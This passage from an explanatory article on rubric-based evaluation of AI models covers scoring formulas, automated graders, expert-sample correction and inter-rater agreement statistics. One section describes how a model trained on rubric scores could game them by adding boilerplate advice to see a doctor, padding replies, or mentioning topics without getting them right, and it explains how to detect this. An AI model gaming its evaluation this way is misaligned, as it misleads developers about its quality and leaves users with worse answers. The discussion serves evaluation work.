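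| Suggests a small amount of soft food | +3 | Yes | 3 |
| Tells her to give a double dose after a missed one | −8 | Yes | −8 |

The reply scores 5 points out of 18, or 28%. Without the advice to double the dose, it would have scored 13, or 72%.

Small changes to the formula can change the score a lot. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version that gives credit for each mistake avoided, so the penalty points are added to the maximum score. The same reply would then earn 13 points out of 26, or 50%, and a blank reply would earn 31% because it doesn't tell her to double the dose.

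It also matters when the organiser applies the floor at zero. In *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) tested their company's medical assistant on a question from a clinician whose haemophilia patient was bleeding and losing blood pressure. The reply earned 7 points for recommending fluids but missed 8 because it gave no specific dose of clotting factor. It missed another 10 because it didn't tell the clinician to call for help in the first sentence or two, and a separate criterion deducted 10 points for the same failure. The total is −3 out of 25, or −12%, which would become zero if the floor were applied to each question. Reviewers should look for such pairs of criteria, because one omission lowered this reply's score by 20 points, perhaps more than the physicians intended.

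Ravichandran and colleagues set negative scores to zero before averaging. But *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), which also follows HealthBench's rules, lets individual scores stay negative. According to *InclusionMed*, HealthBench Professional, the later test for clinicians, applies the floor of zero only to the final average. If one reply scores 80% and another −60%, the average is 40% with a floor on each reply and 10% without. A floor on each reply also gives a dangerous reply the same score as a useless one, since both get zero.

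### Weighing a dangerous error

Under this formula, points earned on positive criteria can offset a dangerous error. A reply that meets all three positive criteria and then tells the daughter to double the dose earns 10 points out of 18, or 56%. A short reply that only warns her about slow-release tablets also earns 56%. A developer looking at average scores can't tell whether a checkpoint produces thin but safe replies or thorough but dangerous ones.

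One remedy is a larger penalty. *EvidenceAgentBench* deducts 6 points for a fabricated citation, more than the 5 it awards for correctly giving both the direction and the size of a treatment's effect. *WHBench* (2026), a test on women's health, deducts 5 points for failing a safety criterion and 1 for poor formatting. But even a large penalty has less effect in a long rubric. If the positive criteria add up to 60 points, a 10-point penalty lowers the score by only 17 percentage points. Sharma and colleagues call their most heavily weighted criteria "mandatory", but their formula just adds up the weights, so a report can miss one and still score well.

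Zheng and colleagues use a threshold instead. Their benchmark has 2,500 cases from Chinese medical practice, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria of equal weight. A reply scores zero if it meets nine or fewer criteria, and each further criterion adds 1/21 of the full score, so a reply that meets 15 earns 28.6%. To set the threshold, the researchers had physicians answer 285 of the cases and a separate group grade the answers, which met an average of 10.19 criteria. As in HealthBench Professional, working physicians wrote far less than the rubrics covered.

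The threshold is meant to stop a reply from getting credit for scattered, generic remarks when it misses the substance of the case. It lowers scores considerably. GPT-5.2, the best of the 11 models tested, met 52.1% of the criteria but scored 32.9%. Ranking the models by the plain share of criteria met gives the same order.

It also penalizes dangerous advice less than HealthBench's formula does, because it has no negative points. A reply that meets 25 of the 30 criteria scores 76% even if it also recommends a double dose. If one of the 30 criteria covers that error, the reply loses about 5 percentage points. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their score can't replace a full safety audit and leave penalties for later work.

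The strictest approach is to fail any reply that breaks a critical rule. PhysicianBench, one of the tests used in *InclusionMed*, passes a case only if the model passes every checkpoint in it. This suits a safety decision but loses information about quality, since a nearly perfect answer gets the same score as a terrible one. A developer would probably do best to report the share of replies with a dangerous error separately from the average score.

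### When a model writes the rubric

Given how long experts take, a developer may be tempted to have a language model write the criteria. *RubricBench* tests how well this works, using 1,147 pairs of replies for which earlier human judgements had established the better one. For a random sample of 100 pairs, Zhang and colleagues had two experienced evaluators pick the better reply with the help of a rubric. They also gave the same task to a Gemini model:

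| Who applied the rubric | Human-written rubric | Gemini-written rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Human evaluators | 92.0% correct | 61.0% correct |
| Gemini | 83.0% correct | 54.0% correct |

Guessing would give 50%. The model did much better with a rubric written by a human than people did with one written by the model, so the quality of the criteria mattered more than who applied them.

The model-written rubrics often missed what the user needed. One user asked, in effect, how much 120,000 would grow in 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric called for a reply that noticed the missing rate and asked for it. The model-written rubric covered the arithmetic, so it favoured a reply that assumed 3%. Across five methods of generating rubrics, models recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and producing more rubrics for each request didn't help.

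The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs, because Zhang and colleagues chose hard ones. In many of them, the worse reply was longer, better formatted or more confident. Newer models may also write better criteria, but Gemini 3 Pro, one of the strongest models they tested, judged only 60.4% of the full set correctly with its own rubrics, compared with 82.5% with human-written ones.

Sharma and colleagues found that models can also make a good rubric worse by editing it. When they had a model expand the human-written criteria with qualifiers and extra examples, agreement between human and automated graders fell by about 20 points on a 100-point scale. They also avoided having experts merely review a model's draft, because the draft may anchor the reviewer's judgment. An expert could still ask a model for suggestions after finishing a first draft, and accept only those that fill a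 gap.

### Meeting the criteria without being better

Even a good human-written rubric leaves things out. It can omit facts that nobody thought of, like the deadline in Anna's tax case, and yes-or-no criteria tend to miss how the parts of a reply fit together. A reply might warn the daughter about slow-release tablets in its ninth paragraph, after three paragraphs on how to crush them, and still meet the criterion. The haemophilia rubric avoided this by requiring the call for help in the first sentence or two, but experts can't specify the position and tone of everything.

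The wording of a criterion may also let a reply earn credit for mentioning a subject without getting it right. Ruan and colleagues found that models produced content for more than 67% of the items on the experts' checklists, but the best model scored only 26.8% when the team compared that content with what experts had written. A summary that names the wrong remedy would meet the criterion "states the remedy sought" but not "states that the plaintiff sought an injunction".

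Generic criteria are easier to meet than specific ones. In *ClinConsensus*, models met 60.2% of the criteria that recur across cases, such as those on communication and disclaimers, but only 38.8% of those about the clinical content of the case. A model trained on rubric scores could therefore raise its score just by learning to end every reply with advice to see a doctor. It could also raise its score by writing longer replies, because about three-quarters of HealthBench's criteria reward a reply for including something, according to *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

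Organisers can test for this. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written answers to medical searches, ran one analysis without any of the criteria about seeking care. A developer could likewise leave out a group of criteria when comparing two checkpoints and see whether the newer one still scores higher. It could also ask experts who haven't seen the rubric to compare the two checkpoints' replies blind. If the rubric score has risen but the experts don't prefer the new replies, the model has probably learned to meet the rubric's criteria without giving better replies.

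### Who applies the rubric

A full run of HealthBench requires 48,562 verdicts for each checkpoint, more than any panel of physicians could give in the days before a launch. So experts increasingly write the criteria and check a sample, while an automated grader grades the rest. OpenAI used this method for one set of biology questions before it released GPT-5.

The grader is a language model that typically receives the conversation, the reply and one criterion, and returns "met" or "not met" with a short reason. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) recommends a separate request for each criterion to limit the halo effect. The accompanying software also lets the grader answer that it cannot assess a criterion.

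A program should add up the verdicts on individual criteria to produce the score. Zhang and colleagues describe a grader that was given a good human-written rubric and asked to choose between two replies. It noted that one reply failed the requirement for complete, reusable code, but chose that reply anyway because its explanation was better. A grader that only returns verdicts on single criteria can't trade one criterion off against another in this way.

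Graders differ widely in strictness. Rao and Callison-Burch used two graders to score reports from OpenAI's Deep Research tool against the same rubrics. The average score was 62.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 77.1% with Gemini 3 Flash. In *ClinConsensus*, GPT-5.1 marked 36.9% of a set of criteria as met, while two groups of physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3%. A developer comparing checkpoints therefore needs to use the same version of the same grader for all of them. GDPval's automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, not far below the 71% agreement among the experts.

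Developers usually justify a grader by its agreement with experts, but that check may not cover most of the criteria. HealthBench's public data for checking graders contains 60,896 verdicts by physicians, all on 34 criteria that many conversations share. When *Does the Citation Matter?* applied HealthBench's rubrics to Google's answers, 85% of the criteria were each specific to one conversation. The physicians' verdicts are only indirect evidence of how well a grader applies those criteria.

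### RAND's comparison of grading methods

In April 2026 RAND, an American policy research organisation, published *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study of how best to instruct an automated grader. The study used four sets of work that people had already scored: 235 argumentative essays by school students, 596 replies to harmful requests, 48 answers to specialist biology questions, and 70 attempts by AI agents to order DNA through a supplier's software. Biologists with doctorates had scored the two biology sets.

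The researchers compared five methods:

- **Single rubric:** the grader gets the experts' whole rubric and gives a score in one request.
- **Metaprompting:** a model first rewrites the rubric in more detail.
- **List of items:** the grader judges each of the experts' items in a separate request, and a program adds up the results.
- **Criteria decomposition:** a model breaks the rubric into smaller criteria, and software adjusts their weights on artificial examples.
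- **DSPy optimisation:** software repeatedly rewrites the prompt to reduce errors on artificial examples.

They measured the average distance between the grader's score and the experts' score, as a share of the scale. On the six-point essay scale, an error of 0.13 is a little over half a point. These are the results for GPT-4.1, one of five models in the study (lower is better):

| Method | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology answers | DNA orders |
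|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 0.134 | 0.098 | 0.120 | 0.038 |
| Metaprompting | 0.131 | 0.436 | 0.129 | 0.133 |
| List of items | – | – | 0.144 | 0.086 |
| Criteria decomposition | 0.136 | 0.235 | – | – |
| DSPy optimisation | 0.202 | 0.469 | 0.122 | 0.188 |

The simplest method was best or nearly best on every set, while some of the elaborate ones failed badly. After DSPy optimisation, four of the five models had the same error on the DNA orders, 0.188. This suggests that the new prompt led them to give nearly every attempt the same score. Dev and colleagues think the optimised prompts fitted the artificial examples too closely.

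The study's headline figure is that the single-rubric method reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points. But the comparison was with weaker graders, GPT-4.1 nano and an older model called Prometheus, which also used a single rubric, so the figure shows the benefit of a stronger model. The evidence for the single-rubric method is the comparison within each column of the table.

These results conflict less than they seem to with the advice to grade one criterion at a time. Criteria decomposition used criteria that a model had written, so its poor performance fits what Zhang and colleagues found. The list-of-items method kept the experts' own items. On the biology answers, it made GPT-4.1 slightly worse but helped weaker models, cutting Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 0.263 to 0.155. A strong model apparently gains little accuracy from separate requests, but unlike a single score, they give the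 developer a record of which criteria a reply failed.

Dev and colleagues also ran a small trial with people who weren't experts. Three administrative assistants graded 47 essays each, and three research assistants graded all 48 biology answers. GPT-4.1's error was 3 percentage points lower than theirs on the essays and 1.5 points lower on the biology answers. The biology difference was not statistically significant, and the essay difference was smaller than a sample of that size can reliably detect. According to an appendix, the researchers neither encouraged nor discouraged the use of AI tools, so some of the graders may have used them.

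Each administrative assistant took about five hours to grade their essays and cost $300. GPT-4.1 graded the same number in ten seconds for 19 cents. Even at typical crowd-work platform rates, people would have cost about 400 times as much as GPT-4.1.

Dev and colleagues recommend using automated graders in place of non-expert graders or alongside them. The study doesn't support replacing experts, whose scores were the standard for judging all the other graders. It also left out reasoning models, and its five models are now old. Current graders may well be more accurate, but someone still has to check them against experts on the specific task they will grade.

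### Correcting the grader with a sample of expert scores

A developer can use expert scores both to check an automated grader and to correct it. *EnterpriseVal* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026), which proposes a system for evaluating AI in companies, recommends a method called prediction-powered inference. The grader scores every output, experts score a random sample, and the average difference between the two sets of scores on that sample is used as the correction.

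Suppose the grader gives 1,000 outputs an average of 0.72. Experts score 100 of them, chosen at random, and give an average of 0.62. The grader gave those same 100 an average of 0.70, so it was too generous by 0.08:

corrected estimate = 0.72 − (0.70 − 0.62) = 0.64

The corrected figure adjusts the experts' 0.62 because the grader scored the 100 sampled outputs slightly lower than the full set, which suggests that the sample was a little worse than average.

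The corrected estimate can also be more precise than the average of the expert scores alone. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 0.25. The average of 100 expert scores then has a standard error, the typical error from random sampling, of 0.025. If the differences between grader and expert have a standard deviation of 0.10, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 0.013. The developer would need roughly 400 expert scores to get the same precision without the grader. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.30, the standard error rises to about 0.031, and the developer would do better to use the expert scores alone.

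The method corrects the grader's bias on average, however large that bias is, but only if the experts rate a random sample of outputs. If they pick the most interesting outputs or skip the longest, the correction will be wrong. The method also does not correct the experts' own mistakes or gaps in the rubric.

The developer needs a new sample for each checkpoint, because a grader may overscore one checkpoint more than another. Suppose the grader gives the next checkpoint 0.76, up from 0.72. If experts find that the grader's scores are now too high by 0.14, the corrected score is 0.62, slightly below the old checkpoint's 0.64. A developer that reused the old correction of 0.08 would report 0.68 and conclude that the model had improved.

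Correcting the average score does not correct the scores of individual replies. If the grader overlooks advice to double the dose in 3 of the 1,000 replies, a random sample of 100 will miss all three about 73% of the time. To find rare errors, experts need to read replies chosen for their risk, such as every reply that mentions a missed dose, and keep those scores separate from the random sample.

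## How agreement between raters is measured

A developer will have trouble using expert scores to correct an automated grader if two experts would score the same output differently. To check for such disagreement, organisers have several raters judge the same outputs separately and measure inter-rater agreement, which is how closely their judgements match.

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of outputs to which two raters give the same rating, but this percentage can be high by chance. Suppose two raters each pass nine outputs out of ten at random. They will both pass about 81% and both fail about 1%, so they will agree on about 82%.

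The percentage also hides what the raters agree about. In this invented example, two physicians pass or fail 100 replies from an early checkpoint and 100 from a later, better one:

| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Both physicians pass the reply | 45 | 78 |
| Both fail it | 35 | 2 |
| Only the first passes it | 10 | 10 |
| Only the second passes it | 10 | 10 |

The two physicians agree on 80 replies for each checkpoint. For the early checkpoint, the first physician fails 45 replies, and the second also fails 35 of those. For the late checkpoint, the first fails 12 replies, and the second also fails only two of those. A developer looking for the remaining bad replies could not rely on either physician's verdict.

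### Cohen's kappa

Cohen proposed the usual correction for chance in 1960. It became the most widely used measure for yes-or-no ratings, according to Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*. The formula is:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often the raters would match if each kept their own pass rate but assigned passes and fails at random. The formula subtracts expected agreement from actual agreement, then divides the result by the largest value that difference could have. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance agreement gives 0, and anything worse than chance gives a negative number.

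Each physician passes 55 of the early checkpoint's replies. By chance, both would pass 0.55 × 0.55 = 30.25% of them and both would fail 0.45 × 0.45 = 20.25%, so expected agreement is 50.5%:

kappa = (0.80 − 0.505) ÷ (1 − 0.505) = 0.60

Each passes 88 of the late checkpoint's replies. Expected agreement is 0.88² + 0.12² = 78.9%, almost as high as the agreement observed:

kappa = (0.80 − 0.789) ÷ (1 − 0.789) = 0.05

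Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox. The low kappa here reflects real disagreement, because the physicians mostly failed different replies. Vach and Gerke point out that 80% agreement can be meaningful if raters pass about half the cases. If each rater passes 90%, however, 80% is the lowest agreement possible, because two raters who each fail 10% can disagree on at most 20%.

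A more serious weakness is that kappa is unstable when failures are rare. If each physician had failed two more of the replies that the other failed, the late checkpoint's kappa would have been 0.34 instead of 0.05. If one rater passes every reply and the other fails at least one, kappa is zero, even if they agree on 99 replies out of 100. A developer that tracks kappa between checkpoints may therefore see it fall simply because the model has improved and there are fewer bad replies to agree on.

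### Gwet's AC1

The statistician Gwet designed an alternative to kappa, AC1, to avoid the paradox. Gwet argues in *Constructing Agreement Coefficients* that raters guess only on hard cases and that competent raters agree on textbook cases for good reason. Kappa's expected agreement instead treats every case as if chance could have decided it.

AC1 keeps kappa's formula but calculates chance agreement differently. It assumes that raters toss a fair coin on hard cases, and so match on half of them. It estimates the share of hard cases from how evenly the verdicts are split, as 4p(1 − p), where p is the raters' average pass rate. Chance agreement is half of that, or 2p(1 − p). These are the results for the two checkpoints:

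| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Chance agreement in kappa | 0.505 | 0.789 |
| Chance agreement in AC1 | 0.495 | 0.211 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

It is plausible that people guess mainly on hard cases, but the estimate of how many cases are hard is much less plausible. For the early checkpoint, the estimate is that at least one physician guessed on 99% of the replies. It is that high only because passes and fails were nearly equal, and it would be the same for a model that obviously succeeded at half its tasks and obviously failed at the rest.

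AC1 can also be high when raters agree no more often than they would by chance. The two people who pass nine replies in ten without reading them get a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.78. With yes-or-no ratings, AC1's allowance for chance can never exceed 0.5, even if some raters answer completely at random, according to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*. Vach and Gerke give a more extreme example, in which two raters each fail ten cases out of 100 but never the same one. The raters' kappa is −0.11 and their AC1 is 0.76.

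The choice of agreement measure can change how much agreement a study appears to find. In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three physicians judged which of two simulated patients was more realistic in each of 41 scenarios. A multi-rater version of kappa was −0.06 despite substantial raw agreement, because most preferences went to the same simulator, so the researchers also reported AC1. One physician, a gastroenterologist, had called the two patients "comparable" in 22 scenarios, mostly outside that specialty. Agreement rose sharply when the researchers looked only at the other 19, and they concluded that the physician had been unsure rather than in disagreement with the others. That may be right, but leaving out cases where a rater declined to choose would raise agreement in almost any study.

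*Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) recommends choosing the main statistic in advance, so that nobody picks the most flattering one afterwards. It also recommends publishing the raw agreement, how common each label was, and the result under at least one other statistic. When two raters pass or fail outputs, an organiser could publish the count for each of the four possible pairs of ratings, which would let readers calculate kappa and AC1.

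### More raters, scales and scores

Fleiss' kappa measures how much three or more raters agree beyond chance when they sort outputs into categories. It estimates chance agreement from all the raters' pooled ratings, so different people can rate different outputs, as long as every output gets the same number of ratings. It handles missing ratings poorly and ignores any order among the categories (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025, *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*).

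Krippendorff's alpha can handle both missing ratings and ordered categories. Its formula is based on disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

With Krippendorff's alpha, the organiser decides how much each kind of disagreement counts, so the measure also works for numbers or sets of labels. It suits projects in which raters join or leave partway through or skip some outputs.

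Weighted kappa measures agreement between two raters on an ordered scale and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, linear weights count a one-point difference as a quarter of the worst possible disagreement and a two-point difference as half. Quadratic weights count them as a sixteenth and a quarter, so raters who often differ by one point tend to get a higher kappa with quadratic weights. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.64 with linear weights and 0.74 with quadratic weights for two people's ratings of legal language. For a measure based on counts, the linear figure was higher, at 0.91 compared with 0.85, presumably because a few of the disagreements were large. Readers need to know which weights were used to judge how good a weighted kappa is.

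For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, which estimates what share of the variation in scores comes from differences between the outputs rather than between the raters. It has several versions. Suppose one lawyer scores three contracts 7, 5 and 3, and a stricter colleague scores them 5, 3 and 1. The version that measures consistency gives a perfect 1, because the colleague's score is two points lower on every contract. The version that measures absolute agreement gives 0.67, because it counts that two-point difference as disagreement.

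Consistency is enough if both lawyers score every output from both checkpoints, because the stricter lawyer lowers both averages equally. But if the stricter lawyer scores most of the new checkpoint's contracts, that checkpoint will look worse than it is, so the developer needs absolute agreement. Geijer and colleagues warn that an intraclass correlation is impossible to understand unless researchers report which version they used.

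### What "moderate" agreement means

Papers often describe these statistics in words. On the best-known scale, by Landis and Koch, a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". Landis and Koch acknowledged that their boundaries were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* describes a similar scale by Altman, in which "substantial" becomes "good" and the lowest positive band is "poor" instead of "slight".

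According to the same guide, how much agreement is enough depends on how people will use the ratings. A kappa of 0.5 might be acceptable when raters judge which of two emails sounds friendlier, but it would be alarming when they judge whether a dose could kill someone.

Applying the Landis and Koch scale to AC1 instead of kappa makes agreement look better. In the invented example, the physicians' agreement on the late checkpoint is "slight" by kappa and "substantial" by AC1. In a real case from *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, two clinicians' agreement on diagnoses of a personality disorder was "moderate" by kappa (0.565) and "substantial" by AC1 (0.757). Vach and Gerke object to using the scale for AC1 because AC1 is usually higher than kappa, often much higher. Geijer and colleagues warn that even two kappas from different studies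 are comparable only in broad terms, because each depends on how common the verdicts were.

### Three studies of expert agreement

Published agreement figures for expert raters vary widely. In GDPval, experts compared a model's work with a human professional's. Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 if the expert preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. They defined agreement as 1 minus the difference between two experts' scores. When one expert calls a tie and the other picks a winner, that counts as half an agreement, so the reported 71% (70.8% before rounding) is not the share of identical verdicts.

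Weighted kappa and Krippendorff's alpha can handle ordered scores, although Patwardhan and colleagues considered kappa and alpha less applicable because their scores were ordered. A correction for chance would have been useful. If wins and losses were equally common, experts answering at random would score 50% with no ties, or about 56% if a third of their verdicts were ties. On those assumptions, a corrected figure would be roughly 0.34 to 0.42.

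In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), three experts from a pool of 16 compared each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports written by AI, and each expert had to choose a winner. Two experts made the same choice 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Random choices would have produced 50% and 25%. Fleiss' kappa was 0.428.

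*MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind benchmark that tests AI agents on professional tasks involving visual material such as blueprints, X-rays and maps. Three experts separately checked work from 50 tasks against a rubric and marked each criterion as passed or failed. Pairs of experts agreed on 99.8% of the verdicts, compared with 57.6% expected by chance.

| Study | What experts decided | Agreement | Corrected for chance |
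|---|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Which work is better, or whether they tie | 70.8%, with half credit for near misses | 0.34–0.42 (rough estimate) |
| Lv and colleagues | Which report is better, with no ties | 71.4% | 0.428 |
| Singh and colleagues | Whether the work meets one criterion | 99.8% | 0.996 |

### Why agreement was so much higher in MKA

Most of the gap probably comes from the form of the question. Lv's experts had to weigh how well each report answered the request and how useful, complete and coherent it was. They had an order of priority for cases where these qualities conflicted, but no fixed weights, so two experts could notice the same faults and still prefer different reports. An MKA criterion states the expected value, the tolerance or the required feature, so the expert only has to check whether it is there. Singh and colleagues say they would expect near-unanimity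 from such criteria. Röttger's experiment on hateful posts supports this explanation, because detailed guidelines made people agree far more often about the same posts.

The options in the two comparison studies were also closer in quality. Lv and colleagues discarded weak reports and gave experts the best two for each request, because obvious winners would have taught their system less. In GDPval, agreement was highest for the less capable models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's. Chance may have raised that agreement, since two graders who each choose the human's work nine times out of ten will often agree even if they choose at random.

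The subject made a smaller difference. In Lv's study, Fleiss' kappa was 0.503 for law and regulation, 0.476 for science and technology, 0.371 for daily life and 0.348 for the arts. If chance agreement was 50% in each subject, experts agreed on about 75% of the legal pairs and 67% of the arts pairs. That eight-point gap is much smaller than the 28-point gap between Lv's overall figure and MKA's. GDPval and MKA also both cover a wide range of professional work. The legal result doesn't show how far lawyers agree, because the experts rotated between topics. They all had at least a master's degree and could hand back pairs outside their expertise.

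The raters' independence is harder to assess. Lv's experts voted separately, without knowing which system had written which report, but they first had to match the researchers' verdicts on at least 80% of 20 practice pairs. The researchers also reviewed batches with a kappa below 0.4 and sent rejected pairs to new raters. These are sensible checks for carelessness, but they probably raised the published agreement figure, so a new group of equally educated readers would probably agree less often.

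The MKA experts also worked separately and blind, and wrote a reason for each verdict. They all used the same list of expected values, so their verdicts are three separate checks of the work against that list but don't check whether the list itself is right. The study covered only the more heavily weighted criteria, so agreement might be different for minor formatting checks. The organisers also removed some criteria that high-scoring work had passed, which probably didn't raise agreement, because obvious passes are easy to agree on.

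A model trained to predict the experts' choices could exceed the 71.4% that Lv and colleagues treat as its practical upper limit, because its target is the majority verdict. By the study's figures, an average expert sided with the majority about 86% of the time, counting that expert's own vote, and a good model could in principle do better than that. Similarly, GDPval's automated grader may not be close to the best possible grader, even though it agreed with experts nearly as often as they agreed with each other.

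### Agreement and correctness

Menzner and Leidner stress that agreement alone does not prove that ratings are valid. Suppose two pharmacists each give the wrong verdict on 10% of a model's replies about drug interactions. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 82% of the replies, and about one in 80 of those shared verdicts will be wrong. If they make the same mistakes because they both learned from the same outdated guideline, they will agree on every reply, and one in ten of their shared verdicts will be wrong.

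To find mistakes that the whole panel shares, the organiser needs to check its ratings against an outside source, such as a laboratory result, a statute or a more recent guideline. Test questions help only if their answers are backed by such a source. Lv and colleagues mixed pairs with predetermined answers into every batch, but those answers were the researchers' own agreed judgements, so an expert who failed the test disagreed with the researchers but was not necessarily wrong.

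An organiser can also raise agreement by adding easy criteria. Menzner and Leidner illustrate this with the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit. People may disagree about whether it shows a duck, a rabbit or both, but they all agree that it shows no other animal, so listing more animals on the rating form raises their agreement. Similarly, suppose two nurses agree on six of ten rubric criteria about whether a hospital discharge letter is safe. If the organiser adds 30 criteria about dates and headings, on which the nurses always agree, their agreement rises from 60% to 90%, even though they still disagree on the same four safety criteria.

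Removing difficult criteria has a similar effect. The nurses might disagree about whether "a frightened patient would understand this letter". If the organiser replaces that criterion with "the letter includes a phone number", the nurses will almost always agree, but the rubric will no longer test whether the patient would understand the letter. Organisers should therefore report agreement for each criterion separately, and find out why raters disagree about a criterion before deleting it.

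## Why experts disagree, and how their ratings are combined

Two physicians may disagree about whether a reply meets a criterion because they have different standards, because one of them missed a sentence, or because they made different assumptions about details missing from the patient's story. Each cause needs a different remedy, so a developer should know why they disagreed before combining their ratings.

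### Disagreement among HealthBench's physicians

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians in HealthBench's public data for checking graders. The physicians judged 29,511 cases, each a reply paired with a criterion, and disagreed on 22.5% of them.

The researchers used variance decomposition to look for the source of the differences. If "met" counts as 1 and "not met" as 0, the judgements average about 0.76, and the variance measures how widely they are spread around that average. The method divides the variance among possible sources. Much of it would come from the physicians if some passed nearly everything and others almost nothing. If all physicians were equally strict but some criteria were much harder to meet, more of it would come from the criteria.

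| Source | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| Which physician judged | 2.4% |
| Which criterion they judged | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 81.8% |

The physicians were about equally strict overall. Their pass rates typically differed from the average by about 7 percentage points, while pass rates for the criteria typically differed by 17 points. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 points.

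### What the leftover 81.8% means

Some of the leftover share reflects differences between cases rather than disagreement between physicians, because the statistical model had no term for the individual case. If half the replies clearly met a criterion, half clearly didn't, and the physicians agreed about every one, the judgements would still vary, and all of that variation would count as leftover.

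The disagreement rate gives a rough estimate of how the leftover share is split. With yes-or-no judgements, the variance within a case is half the share of pairs of physicians who disagree. About 22% of pairs disagreed, so this variance is 0.11, or 61% of the total of 0.18. Subtracting the 2.4% for strictness leaves about 58% for disagreement over particular cases. The other 23 points or so of the leftover share come from differences between replies that the physicians agreed about.

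Even the 58% combines physicians' steady views about particular kinds of case, such as always wanting a warning about fever in young babies, with changes in the same physician's judgement from day to day. Separating the two requires the same person to judge the same case more than once, and HealthBench has no repeated judgements of this kind. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked at the same breast biopsies twice and repeated their own diagnosis for only 53% of the cases with atypia, or abnormal-looking cells. They suggest that such inconsistency could make up 20% to 40% of the leftover variance, but that is a guess based on a different task.

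They also conclude that the limit on agreement is "largely structural". Their evidence shows only that the features they tested don't explain most of the disagreement, and other features might.

### Missing context and other causes

In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. This let Borgohain and Mariathas compare disagreement rates across 8,526 cases:

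| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only true medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55. True medical uncertainty had no detectable effect (a multiplier of 1.01), although the margin of error (0.82 to 1.25) does not rule out a modest one.

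Physicians may disagree about a reply when the question leaves out information that matters. If a parent asks how much fever medicine to give a child but doesn't mention the child's weight, one physician may want the model to ask for it first, while another accepts general advice. When medicine has no settled answer, physicians can still agree that a good reply should say so.

An organiser could reduce this disagreement by adding the child's weight to the prompt. But real parents leave it out, and if a developer wants to know how its model responds when they do, it would be better to keep the prompt and write a criterion that states whether the model should ask for the weight. Either change would leave most of the disagreement, because the uncertainty labels explained only about 3% of its variation.

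The researchers found no sign that physicians disagreed less when judging cases in their own specialty, but the test was weak. The data don't include the physicians' specialties, so the researchers had a language model sort the conversations into 26 fields and assumed that each physician's specialty was the field they graded most often. On average, only 42% of a physician's cases fell into that field. Many of the guesses must have been wrong, which could hide a real effect.

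Physicians disagreed slightly more on criteria that called for a value judgement than on factual ones. They also disagreed more about borderline replies than about clearly good or bad ones, though this is partly circular because the same votes were used to measure quality. Attempts to predict disagreement from the text did little or no better than guessing. A developer therefore can't rely on simple features, such as a reply's length, to choose which replies need a second physician.

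### Overlooked errors and different standards

Raters sometimes disagree only because one of them overlooked an error. For *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) collected chatbot replies to questions about cystic fibrosis and childhood infections. Medical professionals, medical students and AI researchers checked the replies section by section, and then GPT-5 also searched them for errors. Where the first raters disagreed with each other or with GPT-5, new reviewers decided whether the section contained an error. Some of these reviewers were medical experts, and others were fact-checkers who looked for published evidence.

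A first-round rater found only about one error in five when judged against these decisions. All three groups of raters, including the medical professionals, missed most of the errors. GPT-5 found 71% of the errors according to the medical experts and 80% according to the fact-checkers. These figures overstate its performance because its own warnings partly determined which sections the reviewers saw.

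The measured accuracy of GPT-5's warnings depended heavily on the choice of reference. When Cecil and Freedman counted only the sections on which all the first raters agreed, 2% of the warnings appeared to be correct. When they included the reviewers' decisions, 90% did. A developer that trusted the first raters' unanimous verdicts would have rejected a useful error detector.

The three psychiatrists whom Jafari and colleagues studied disagreed because they had different priorities, so more careful reading would not have settled their disagreements. One asked first whether an answer could hurt someone, and averaged 4.19 out of 5, the highest of the three. Another cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and averaged 3.76. The third looked for attention to the user's culture and circumstances, and averaged 3.64. They disagreed more about answers on suicide than on ADHD,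 which is worrying because mistakes about suicide matter more.

Differences in strictness therefore mattered much more in this panel than among HealthBench's physicians, perhaps partly because of the scale. A strict and a lenient physician can both mark a criterion as met, but they may choose different scores on a five-point scale.

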